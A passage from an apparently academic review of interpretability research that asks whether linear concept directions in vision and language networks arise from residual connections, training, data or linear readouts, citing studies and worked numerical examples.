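Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, read concepts with a whole network. They copy the classifier and fine-tune some of its later layers to predict concepts instead of categories. If g(a) is the copy's score for a concept and h(a) the original's score for a category, the concept's importance is

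∇g(a) · ∇h(a) / ‖∇g(a)‖²

To a first approximation, the smallest step that raises g by one unit is ∇g/‖∇g‖², and the formula gives the effect of that step on h. If g is linear, that effect is the sensitivity TCAV uses, apart from a scale factor.

Bai and colleagues used the same bird attributes and ranked them by importance for each photograph. They then measured what share of the bird's labelled attributes appeared in the top 30:

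| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.2% | 97.6% |
| Inception v3 | 73.5% | 98.2% |
| 50-layer ResNet | 61.5% | 97.8% |

TCAV did worst in the residual network, although Crabbé and van der Schaar's smaller gap would lead one to expect the opposite. The size of Concept Gradient's advantage over TCAV is uncertain, because the introduction of *Concept Gradient* reports a difference of only 6% between the two methods' best results. A method can also score well on this measure by listing attributes the bird has, even if they did not affect the classification.

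A nonlinear probe can compute a concept that the original network never computed, because with enough layers and training it could extract almost any information that remains in the activations. Bai and colleagues' results show that the activations contain enough information to predict the attributes, but not that the original network combined this information into a concept.

*Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) reports a similar advantage for nonlinear readers, including a convolutional one, but the network being read was a fully connected one that chose which chess piece to move, so the result isn't evidence about convolutional networks. A linear reader was right 77% of the time about whether White was ahead in material, while nonlinear readers reached 81%. White was ahead in 76% of positions, so the linear reader did barely better than always answering yes. Material advantage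 can be read linearly from the input because it is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so some hidden layers evidently make a concept harder to read linearly.

### Regions as the basic objects

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, question whether directions are the right objects to look for. In a network with ReLUs, each ReLU in the later layers divides the activation space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. The boundaries between these parts cut the space into a huge number of cells, called polytopes. Within one cell, every ReLU stays on or off, so the later layers compute a single linear function plus a constant. A step in the same direction can have different effects in different cells.

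The earlier zebra score, h(a) = ReLU(a) − 2 · ReLU(a − 1), has three cells. Increasing a has no effect on the score below a = 0, raises it between 0 and 1, and lowers it above 1.

Black and colleagues tested this view in GoogLeNet, a plain network, and in the transformer language model GPT-2. They gave each activation vector a code that records which later ReLUs are on, and measured the density of boundaries between two images as the number of differences between their codes per unit of distance. In GoogLeNet, this density was slightly but significantly higher between images of different categories than between images of the same category. The gap grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

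Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant keeps their direction but can change the category the network assigns, for example from cougar to cheetah. The results gave less support to Black and colleagues' prediction that such changes would happen where boundaries are dense. The densest boundaries lay about halfway between the original activations and zero, but many changes happened at large scales, where boundaries are sparse.

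Constants in the network could explain some of these changes even when no ReLU switches. Suppose that within one cell the scores for two categories at scale s are 2s and s + 1.5. At s = 1 the scores are 2 and 2.5, and at s = 2 they are 4 and 3.5, so the higher-scoring category changes.

Black and colleagues found evidence for both regions and directions. They grouped nearby activations and found that most groups had one recognisable meaning. They then looked for directions with a method that rebuilds activations from non-negative amounts of a few vectors. These directions also had largely consistent meanings in both networks, even across cells. Neighbouring cells differ in the state of only one ReLU, so their linear functions are usually similar.

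### Directions that hold in part of the space

A concept that has no single direction across all images may still have one for some of them. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the two views are identical within a single cell. Crabbé and van der Schaar likewise note that the gradient of their density, ∇ρ(a), acts as a local CAV, pointing towards activations where the concept is more common. *Concept Gradient* uses ∇g(a) in a similar way. Both gradients can differ between images.

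Treating concept directions as local answers the objection, but it can also make the claim trivial. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough distance, so a local direction exists wherever the gradient isn't zero. It is more useful to know how far one can move before the direction stops working. One could test this by computing ∇g at one image, adding it to the activations of others and checking how often the concept score rises. The smile vectors for VGG-19 worked for one aligned face at a time, while some directions in GoogLeNet kept their meaning much more widely.

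## Plain convolutional networks compared with residual networks and transformers

How far through a network a concept direction remains usable depends on how the next layer transforms it. A plain layer and a residual block respond differently to a step along that direction. In a two-unit example with activation vector a, concept direction v = (1, 0), and weight matrix W with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), the plain layer computes ReLU(Wa) and the residual block computes a + ReLU(Wa).

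| Input a | Plain output, without and with v | Shift | Residual output, without and with v | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) and (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) and (2, 4) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (2, 1) and (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (5, 2) and (7, 2) | (2, 0) |

At (1, 2), the first unit's weighted sum is −1. Adding v raises it only to 0, so ReLU returns zero both times and the plain layer's output does not change. In the residual block, adding v changes the output at both inputs, because the block adds a to the layer's output. The change has a different length at each input, so the residual block still fails the layer-consistency condition in *Explaining Explainability*, which requires the same shift at every input.

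A residual connection doesn't guarantee that a direction survives. A block that adds (−a₁, 0) to its input erases the first coordinate. A plain layer can also preserve directions; if its W is the identity matrix, it passes on every non-negative activation unchanged. But a plain layer needs weights that preserve a direction, whereas a residual block keeps it by default unless its weights cancel it.

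The original ResNet has a weaker version of this default, because a ReLU follows each addition. If a block adds (−3, 0) to both (1, 2) and (2, 2), the sums are (−2, 2) and (−1, 2). ReLU turns both into (0, 2), so the step between them is lost, just as in the plain layer. Downsampling also interferes, because where the network shrinks its grid and adds channels, the shortcut usually contains its own convolution, which turns v into a different vector or removes it. The 34-layer ResNet does this three times, so at best a direction stays the same within one stage of the network.

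Within a stage, however, the additions give all blocks a common set of axes. Godfrey and colleagues show that reordering a residual network's units leaves what it computes unchanged only if every layer that the additions connect is reordered in the same way. Unit 17 in one block therefore corresponds to unit 17 in the next, which isn't true of AlexNet or VGG.

None of this means that plain networks can't compute the same things. Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, studied simplified networks without batch normalisation in which each shortcut spans a single layer. They can convert any such residual network into a plain one with equally many parameters that computes exactly the same function, and the reverse. If the addition comes before the ReLU, the conversion takes one line:

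ReLU(Wx + x) = ReLU((W + I)x)

In these networks, any difference in performance must come from initialisation and training. For example, if W starts close to zero, the residual layer initially copies its non-negative inputs, while the plain layer ReLU(Wx) outputs values close to zero.

The conversion doesn't work when the shortcut passes over a ReLU, as it does in real ResNets and transformers. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025) report that fully connected ReLU networks of a fixed width represent a generically different set of functions when they have such skip connections. A wider plain block could still imitate the residual one by using some of its units to copy the input and then adding the copies back. A plain network can therefore have something like a residual stream, but it has to learn it and use units to carry it.

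### Which architecture has the most detectors?

Zhou and colleagues dissected the last convolutional layer of five architectures and ranked them by number of unique detectors, from most to fewest: ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. DenseNet's second place weakens the case that residual connections explain the ranking, because DenseNet has none. Each of its layers receives the concatenated outputs of earlier layers, with no addition, so it is a plain network by the definition used for GoogLeNet.

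The ResNet and DenseNet in this comparison were much deeper than VGG, with 152 and 161 layers against 16. Both had bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25, whereas the best bus unit in the VGG-16 that Gale and colleagues tested reached 0.15. Depth can't explain the whole ranking, since GoogLeNet has 22 layers and ranked below VGG.

Layer width also affects the comparison, because more units mean more chances to match a concept. The last layer of the 152-layer ResNet has 2,048 units, VGG's has 512 and AlexNet's has 256. VGG has the most unique detectors per unit, but that measure is unfair to wide layers. Broden has only 1,197 concepts, so a layer of 2,048 units could never score above 58%, while VGG's could in principle reach 100%.

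Accuracy is another confounder. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors also tended to have activations that worked better for classifying images from other datasets, so ResNet may have more detectors because it is a better network. Batch normalisation probably has the opposite effect, lowering the counts for the top two architectures, since both use it and it reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet.

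The ranking therefore comes from one method and the same training photographs, but the networks differ in nearly everything else, so it can't show that residual addition produces detectors. A comparison by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that the ResNet's many detectors depend on the ReLU at the output of each block, which plain networks also have. Their modified 50-layer ResNet kept its residual connections but had no ReLU after the addition, and far fewer of its units matched a concept than in the standard version.

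### Removing the residual connections

Plain networks also appear to do worse in some earlier results, such as the more frequent contradictions between layers in the Elements network and the larger gap between flat and curved boundaries in Inception v3. Both results come from comparisons of very different architectures, and the first comparison also used different data.

In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained a matched pair of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories. One was an ordinary 18-layer ResNet and the other was the same network without its residual connections. The residual version classified 84.61% of photographs correctly and the plain version 79.05%.

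They also trained a linear probe on every layer to predict the category. In the plain version, as in VGG, the probes stopped improving with depth soon after the receptive field (the part of the image that can influence one activation) became larger than the image. Later layers contributed little because they had no new parts of the image to combine. With residual connections, the probes kept improving beyond that point. Richter and colleagues attribute this to the addition in each residual connection, which mixes signals with small and large receptive fields, so some information can bypass early layers and be processed later.

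This is a fair comparison, and the residual network performs better. But the probes detect the ten training categories, not concepts such as stripes, and the architecture suited neither version because its receptive field grows to 413 pixels. Changing the residual network's first layers so that the receptive field reached only 109 pixels raised its accuracy to 91.95%, a gain of 7.3 points, compared with 5.6 points from residual connections. Plain VGG-style networks also outperformed the original 18-layer ResNet on these photographs.

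Probe accuracy in the residual networks also dropped sharply at some late layers and then recovered. Richter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was skipping those layers. In their view, the layer's own output held little useful information, but the category could still be read from the sum of that output and the skip connection. A plain network has no skip connections, so it can't classify well if one of its layers loses the category information.

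*Residual Alignment* (2024) provides the closest matched test of whether directions stay stable from layer to layer. It computes the Jacobian of each block in a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in the block's input change its output. Its top singular vectors are the input directions that change the output most and the directions of the resulting output changes. These vectors lined up across blocks in the ResNet, but not when the experiment was repeated without skip connections.

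The result agrees with the two-unit calculation, but it is limited evidence about concepts. The aligned part of each Jacobian has at most as many dimensions as there are categories, which suggests that the aligned directions represent the training labels rather than concepts such as stripes or wheels. A plain network could also represent a concept with a different vector in each layer, which would look like no alignment even if the network preserved the concept. One could test for this by multiplying a concept's vector by each layer's Jacobian and comparing the result with the CAV found in the next layer.

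*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) provides less direct evidence of shared axes. Deleting a single layer from a trained residual network barely affected its performance, while deleting one from VGG greatly reduced VGG's performance. In a residual network the deletion removes one term from a sum, whereas in VGG it gives the next layer activations on axes that layer was not trained on. But VGG and the residual networks also differ in depth, and a very deep network can more easily do without one layer.

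Residual connections may matter most for whether there is anything to read at all. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, trained 4,084 small networks on artificial regression tasks with 32 training examples each. They tracked the stable rank of each layer's activation matrix H:

stable rank = ‖H‖_F² / σ₁²

where ‖H‖_F² is the sum of the squared activations and σ₁ is the largest singular value. A stable rank of 1 means that all activations lie along one line, so the layer can't keep two independent concepts apart. In 27% of the runs, at least one layer was in this state early on and never left it. The problem grew with depth and was rarer with residual connections. After adjusting for depth, optimiser and other settings, Gowda and Mittal found that residual networks had about 5.5 times the odds of fitting their training data closely.

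A plain network that trains badly may therefore have poor concept directions for reasons largely unrelated to how later layers use a sum. AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet all train well, so the finding is more relevant to very deep plain networks. Comparing the 18-layer plain and residual networks of He and colleagues would avoid the problem because their error rates are almost equal, but no published study seems to have dissected them or compared their CAVs.

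### Transformers without a residual stream

Making a matched pair of transformers is harder. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), a standard transformer without skip connections failed to train, and its training loss stayed at around 7.5. In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to self-attention, the operation that mixes information between positions, and note that convolutional networks perform well without skips. According to *Cutting the Skip*, careful initialisation can recover the stabilising effect of residual connections, which makes comparisons possible.

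An earlier experiment removed the residual connections from only one block at a time. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that layers before the altered block then had very little similarity to layers after it, and that performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. Rotating a layer's axes does not change the similarity measure, CKA, so a rotation alone cannot explain the low similarity. The fairly small loss of performance suggests that a transformer can perform nearly as well without keeping its representation uniform across layers.

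Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026) make the most informative comparison in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*. They studied transformers that generate images by removing noise. An encoder produces a description of the noisy image, and a decoder uses that description to denoise it. The researchers removed the residual connections around attention and around the fully connected layers in every encoder block, trained the whole model on ImageNet, froze it, and trained linear classifiers on the encoder's activations.

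One classifier predicted the ImageNet category. Others labelled each part of a photograph, for example as sky or sofa, and received a score for their average IoU over all labels. The labelling test is close to Net2Vec, and one of its datasets, ADE20K, is even a source of Broden. For the smaller of two model sizes, the best single block gave these results:

| Encoder | Encoder and decoder blocks | ImageNet accuracy | IoU on VOC2012 | IoU on ADE20K |
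|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 20 and 4 | 59.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Residual | 12 and 12 | 51.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| Residual, with the new initialisation and combined outputs | 20 and 4 | 60.4% | 43.1% | 23.1% |
| Residual-free | 12 and 12 | 60.9% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

At equal depth, the residual-free encoder is almost 10 points ahead on ImageNet. But it also has a new initialisation and passes the sum of all its blocks' outputs to the decoder. Those two changes alone raised the 20-block residual encoder from 59.6% to 60.4%. Ji and colleagues don't report results with them for the 12-block version, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from removing the residual connections. The labelling results are easier to interpret because the same two changes made the residual encoder worse there, so they are unlikely to explain the residual-free encoder's lead.

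At the larger model size, the residual-free encoder scored only slightly higher than the residual encoder on ImageNet (62.4% against 61.8%) and slightly lower on ADE20K (27.6% against 27.9%). Ji and colleagues suggest that residual connections help with complicated scenes by mixing coarse and fine information into every block. When the classifiers could use several blocks at once, the residual-free encoder scored higher on all three labelling datasets.

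A variant of the residual-free encoder without the summed output or the learned factors that scale each block's output scored only 0.2 points lower on ImageNet and 1.1 points lower on labelling. The encoder's results therefore depend little on the final sum, which might have given the blocks a common set of axes, like a residual stream that they add to but take no input from. Categories and objects can be about as easy to read linearly in a transformer that never adds a block's input to its output as in one that does.

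*Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) points the same way with a gentler change. It replaces the residual connections of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, with shortcuts that weaken the input before adding it:

y = αx + F(x), with α below 1 in deeper layers

Linear probes on the modified network reached 72.7% on ImageNet, a significant improvement over the standard version. The explanation proposed in both studies is that an unweakened shortcut keeps feeding low-level details into later layers, where they interfere with more abstract features. The persistence that makes the residual stream attractive for following directions would then also be a drawback.

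Removing residual connections also changes the distribution of activations. In controlled comparisons, *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) finds that residual transformers develop heavy-tailed activations, with occasional extreme values, whereas residual-free ones can stay close to a normal distribution. Extreme values increase the sampling error of a difference of averages, so CAVs from residual transformers might need more images. Computing CAVs in both kinds of transformer from the same photographs would be a simple way to check this.

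All of these probes measure how well a concept can be read from a network's activations. They don't test whether adding a concept's vector has a more predictable effect in networks with residual connections, which is the advantage one would expect from the two-unit calculation.

### Many directions, but bounded ones

Large vision transformers have a residual stream, so they can be used to test whether one is enough to make concepts behave like ideal directions. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. DINOv2 splits an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token, which has 768 numbers in the version they used.

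The longer 2025 version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* writes the linear representation hypothesis as a = zD, where the rows of D are directions of length one and z holds their amounts. It then sets three conditions:

- There are far more directions than dimensions.
- Any two directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Only a few amounts are non-zero for any one token.

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 directions in activation space, about 42 per dimension, and to represent each token as a weighted sum of at most eight of them. They required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, because ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different directions in each training run. The sums reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

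Many of the directions had recognisable meanings. The 50 most important for dividing an image into objects all responded along outlines. Others responded to shadows or converging lines and helped to estimate depth. For many ImageNet categories, one important direction was active everywhere except on the object, but became inactive when the researchers removed the object from the image. It seems to represent that the object, such as a rabbit, is elsewhere in the image.

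Nearly all of the directions that a sparse autoencoder found in DINOv2 involved many units, while the concept vectors that Net2Vec found in AlexNet were partly aligned with single units. This fits the idea that ReLU causes the alignment, but the two models also differ in their training images, task and size. The methods differ too, since Net2Vec fits vectors to human labels and a sparse autoencoder doesn't.

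The directions also did not fully meet the conditions. Some were much closer together than random directions would be, and those that mattered for the same task tended to cluster. A few, which signalled position in the image, were almost always active. Within one image, the tokens formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes, even after the researchers removed position information.

Fel and colleagues therefore propose that concepts in DINOv2 are bounded regions around typical examples, called archetypes. A token for a brown rabbit would combine a point near "rabbit" in a region of animals with a point near "brown" in a region of colours. The idea comes from how attention works, since each attention head returns a weighted average of a set of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and the heads' outputs are added together.

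Suppose one attention head outputs a weighted average of (0, 0) and (2, 0), and another outputs a weighted average of (0, 0) and (0, 1). The first output lies on a segment of length 2 and the second on a segment of length 1, so their sum lies in a 2×1 rectangle. Moving an activation to the right within the rectangle makes it more like (2, 0), but moving it past the edge gives an activation that these heads cannot produce. The rectangle is the Minkowski sum of the two segments, which is where the "Minkowski Representation Hypothesis" gets its name.

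The argument about attention is correct, but it doesn't show that concepts occupy fixed regions. The vectors that a head averages depend on the image, so the rectangle can change between images. A transformer's fully connected layers also add to the residual stream without computing averages.

The experiments are suggestive but not conclusive. Straight lines between tokens left the area where real tokens lie, while paths built from short steps between neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. That result was almost guaranteed, because those paths pass through real tokens. With about ten archetypes per image, averages of archetypes reproduced the tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. But the archetypes had an easier task, because each set only has to fit one image, while the autoencoder's directions have to fit all of them. Fel and colleagues call the idea a working hypothesis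 and present their evidence as preliminary.

They also prove that activations alone can't reveal which regions produced them. For instance, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles. Someone would need to look at the individual heads to tell which sum produced it.

### Large steps along a direction

If the hypothesis is right, steering a token past the archetype shouldn't strengthen the concept and will eventually produce something unnatural. Fel and colleagues connect this to earlier reports that the effect of steering with directions from sparse autoencoders levels off, or even reverses, when the added vector becomes too long.

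Such a plateau has a simpler possible cause. Most language transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer and before the final readout. Ignoring a constant factor, adding αv to a stream x then gives

(x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖

which approaches v/‖v‖ as α grows. With x = (0, 3) and v = (1, 0), the first coordinate after rescaling is 0.71 for α = 3, 0.89 for α = 6 and 0.97 for α = 12. Each doubling adds less than the one before, although nothing in this example limits the concept to a region. A plateau by itself is therefore weak evidence for archetypes. A reversal would need another explanation, such as the way later layers respond to unusual activations.

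VGG has no such rescaling. Its category scores are piecewise linear functions of the activations, with finitely many pieces, so far enough along any line through activation space, each score rises or falls at a constant rate or doesn't change. Increasingly long steps in VGG's "striped" direction could therefore raise its zebra score without limit, but that wouldn't make the direction better than a transformer's, because no photograph produces such extreme activations.

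A comparison of steering in plain and residual networks should use step lengths that occur in real images. For each version of the 18-layer network, one could compute the difference between the average activations for striped and non-striped images, add a quarter, half and all of it to the activations for photographs of horses, and record how often the zebra score rises. Comparing the smile vectors in VGG-19 with the steering of language models can't replace this test, because the two differ in method and data.

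## What produces linear concept directions: data, training, linear readouts or residual addition

Concepts such as stripes and airplanes are readable in AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, so something other than residual addition must be able to produce concept directions. One candidate is the last layer, which takes weighted sums, so training has to arrange the activations before it in a way that weighted sums can use. Another is gradient descent, which may itself favour parallel concept vectors. Or the images and their labels may already have a roughly linear structure that the network only has to preserve. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

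| Explanation | In a trained plain network | In an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Good directions for whatever the next linear step uses, above all the training categories | No directions expected |
| Training | Directions as good as in a residual network with the same labels | No directions expected |
| Data | Good directions for concepts that the images or labels already arrange linearly | Some directions from the start |
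| Residual addition | Few or poor directions outside the last layers | Better directions with addition than without |

More than one explanation can be true, and the readout and training explanations overlap.

### Separability that rises with depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured how well a linear probe can predict the training categories from each layer's activations. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only at the eighth block, by one percentage point.

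The probes used each channel's average over all positions, which gave them three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the last block. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the later probes having more features. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across blocks 8 to 13, which all have 1,024 channels.

They repeated the experiment on Inception v3, which has no residual connections, after about two weeks of training. Each probe received 1,000 randomly chosen activations. The error again fell almost steadily with depth, but they show it only as a colour scale, so readers can't compare the size of the drop with the ResNet's.

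Alain and Bengio attribute the pattern to the last layer, the only one where the training loss directly rewards linear separability. They call any separability in earlier layers a by-product. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the last layer, and they describe the pattern's regularity as surprising and worth investigating.

Their explanation also covers only the training categories. In the earlier example of zebras, cows, lions and tigers, a linear readout can identify every animal even though no line separates the striped ones from the plain ones.

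Concepts can become harder to decode linearly near the network's output. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used images that combine one object's outline with another's texture. Linear classifiers applied to the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, which has no residual connections, identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Shape accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers. In a 50-layer ResNet, accuracy just before the final average pooling was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture, so AlexNet's figure was higher for shape but lower for texture.

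### Is a convolution a linear readout?

The linear readout explanation is stronger if it includes every layer, not just the last, because whatever a convolutional unit's weighted sum detects is linearly readable from the layer below.

The airplane unit in VGG-16's conv5_3 takes a weighted sum of 3×3×512 = 4,608 activations from conv5_2. ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged, so applying a positive threshold to the unit's output is the same as applying it to the sum. The unit's weights therefore define an "airplane" direction in conv5_2. Projecting each 3×3 patch of conv5_2 activations onto this direction and taking the highest value distinguishes airplane images from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the same as the unit.

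Whenever network dissection finds a detector for a concept, the layer below must therefore have a direction for that concept, with or without residual connections. But conv5_2 has its own ReLU, so its inputs need not have an airplane direction. The argument also does not explain why training produced an airplane detector.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make a similar argument for transformers. They list an additive residual stream among their assumptions and conclude that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. Their full proof has four steps, where h(c) stands for the activations in context c and W for a matrix that reads them:

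1. Assume that some weights φ recover the concept's value from Wh(c). This value equals w · h(c), with w = Wᵀφ.
2. Two contexts with the same value have the same w · h(c), so their activations differ only perpendicular to w.
3. Split h(c) into a relevant part, which has the same reading along w, and a remainder perpendicular to w.
4. The relevant parts from all contexts span a subspace, which doesn't depend on any single context.

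No step uses residual addition. W could just as well hold the filters of a VGG layer.

The theorem also proves less than its name, "Invariant Subspace Necessity", suggests, because step 1 already assumes that the concept is linearly readable. The split in step 3 isn't unique, although Saurez and colleagues say it is. With w = (1, 0) and h = (2, 5), the relevant part could be (2, 0), (2, 5) or anything else with a first coordinate of 2. Requiring the relevant part to lie along w would make it unique, but the subspace would then be the probe's direction. The proof establishes readability, but it doesn't show that adding the concept moves the activations along that direction, which composability requires.

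They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear readout with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the nonlinear readout reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20% (guessing among the 97 possible answers would give about 1%). In some other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

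A transformer with a residual stream can therefore solve a task without making the answer linearly readable. This is evidence that residual addition alone isn't enough to produce linear concept directions, and it supports the linear readout as a cause, although linear structure also appeared in some runs that didn't require it.

The result matters for plain networks because the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG together form a nonlinear readout of the last convolutional layer, conv5. Nothing forces the categories, let alone a concept such as stripes, to be linearly readable from conv5 as a whole. Only the weighted sums that the next layer computes from conv5 have to be useful.

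### Log-odds and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the cause of linear concept directions in the training objective. Their mathematical model of language has no layers. It gives each context d a vector f(d) and each possible next word c a vector g(c), then applies softmax to f(d) · g(c) to get the word's probability. Each word stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the others open.

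Softmax implies that

ln [p(queen | d) / p(king | d)] = f(d) · [g(queen) − g(king)]

Suppose the model has learned that, when the context doesn't specify gender, the odds of female to male are the same for rulers as for commoners. Then f(d) · [g(queen) − g(king)] must equal f(d) · [g(woman) − g(man)] for every such context d. The two bracketed vectors can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to every such f(d), and a difference in those directions doesn't affect these predictions.

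Equal odds are a strong assumption, so they add an argument about gradient descent. Some contexts rule out one gender, and to push the probability of "king" towards zero in a female context, training has to keep increasing f(d) · [g(queen) − g(king)]. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent turns g(queen) − g(king) towards the direction that separates the female context from the male one by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two contexts, so "queen − king" and "woman − man" both converge to it.

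In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In the language model LLaMA-2, vectors for contexts and words also aligned better when they represented matching concepts, but the similarities were much lower.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear representations are not specific to an architecture. They expect their ideas to extend to fields such as vision but test them only on language. An image classifier has the same last step as a language model, with the last hidden layer's activations in place of f(d) and a category's weights in place of g(c). Their argument could then explain why the difference between the weights for "zebra" and "horse" might be parallel to the difference for another pair of categories.

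This argument explains less about how stripes are represented in VGG's middle layers, because it applies only to the vectors combined at the final softmax. It also requires categories for the various combinations of concepts, and ImageNet has zebras and horses but no striped counterpart for most of its categories. The argument is a more detailed version of the readout explanation, since the model makes its predictions through a linear readout of f(d).

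### How images and labels set the alignment

The exact solutions of Yang and colleagues apply directly to composability. Their example uses red and blue squares and circles. Let u_red be the average activation for red squares minus that for red circles, and define u_blue in the same way. The alignment of the shape concept is the cosine of the angle between u_red and u_blue. It equals 1 if changing a circle to a square shifts the average activation in the same direction for both colours.

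The alignment depends on two kinds of variation. One separates squares from circles. The other is an interaction, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two groups. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape, then

alignment = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In a linear network with one hidden layer, training ends at

alignment = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

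where ν_x is the ratio in the images and ν_y the ratio in the labels.

If the network is trained to output shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the alignment after training is 1 for any images. If each of the four combinations instead has its own category, much as each kind of object does in ImageNet, shape and interaction are equally strong in the labels, so ν_y is 1. With ν_x = 0.25, the alignment is then 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 in the raw images but 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 in the trained network. Training on category labels can therefore make concept vectors less parallel than they were in the pixels.

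Depth increases the influence of the labels. With L hidden layers, the final alignment satisfies

arctanh(alignment) = [arctanh(alignment in images) + L · arctanh(alignment in labels)] / (L + 1)

In the example with four categories, the alignment in the labels is 0, so four hidden layers reduce the final value from 0.33 to 0.14. Depth helps only if the labels are better aligned than the images.

The alignment can rise well above its final value before falling to it. With very small initial weights, it comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time. So networks trained on the same data can have different concept directions, depending on their initial weights and when training stops.

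In very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and separate labels for shape and colour, perfect alignment requires ν_x to be at most 1, meaning the alignment in the images must not be negative. Linear networks have no such requirement. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment in ReLU networks depends more on the images and less on the labels.

They also prove that applying ReLU never strengthens positive alignment and generally weakens it. For instance, suppose a unit's weighted sum is −1 for blue circles, 0 for red circles and blue squares, and 1 for red squares. Being a square adds 1 to the sum for either colour. After ReLU, the values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so being a square adds 1 for red objects and nothing for blue ones. According to their formula, if shape and colour are equally strong and perfectly aligned in a very wide layer, with no other variation, ReLU reduces the alignment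 from 1 to 1/(π − 1) ≈ 0.47.

Plain networks could seem less linear than transformers simply because of where researchers measure them. Researchers usually take CAVs from AlexNet-like networks just after a ReLU, whereas they read a transformer's residual stream after an addition. Taking the plain network's activations before the ReLU would be an easy way to check this.

The effect also occurs in transformers, because the layers that write to the residual stream contain nonlinear functions. Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear function in the fully connected block just before each measurement. In the vision transformer DINOv3, the alignment of shape improved or stayed the same in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4, it improved for all 18 concepts they tested, but the probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

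Their theory contains no residual addition, since each layer's output replaces its input, but they tested its predictions about depth and initial weights on small ResNets. Final alignment rose with depth, as predicted, and maximum alignment fell with larger initial weights. These results support the explanation based on data and training but don't confirm it for networks without residual connections.

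### Are the directions already in the pixels?

Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Spectral Principal Paths*, propose that concept directions already exist in the raw input. According to their input-space linearity hypothesis, changing only the concept always shifts the input in the same direction, although examples also vary in other ways. Training then amplifies the concept's direction relative to this other variation.

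Their main theory models the network as a product of matrices, W_L … W_1 x. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, so a concept's direction grows if it lines up with a strongly stretched direction in every layer. This could happen in a network without residual connections, and they discuss an extension to networks that have them. But their experiments use only Idefics2-8B, a vision-language model built on transformers. The concept's directions in neighbouring layers became more similar with depth, with a cosine similarity near 0.95 in the last layers. This similarity doesn't show that the direction came from the pixels.

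The hypothesis that linear concept directions are already present in the data is plausible for average colour in photographs but implausible for stripes. If we measure brightness relative to grey, a plain grey row of pixels is (0, 0, 0, 0, …). A striped row might be (1, −1, 1, −1, …), and shifting the stripes by one pixel gives its negative, (−1, 1, −1, 1, …). A linear probe that outputs w · x + b for one striped row outputs −w · x + b for the other. Both outputs can be positive only if b is positive, and b is the probe's output for plain grey. A linear probe on the pixels therefore cannot detect both striped rows without also detecting plain grey.

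One convolution and one ReLU, followed by averaging and a threshold, can detect the stripes. On either striped row, a filter with weights p and q gives sums that alternate between p − q and q − p. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average over a long row is |p − q|/2 for both striped rows and 0 for plain grey.

The filter can be random, as long as p and q differ. So stripes can be read linearly with no training, no linear readout of categories and no residual addition. Stripes in a real photograph would be harder to read this way, because the filter also responds to all other edges.

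### Untrained networks

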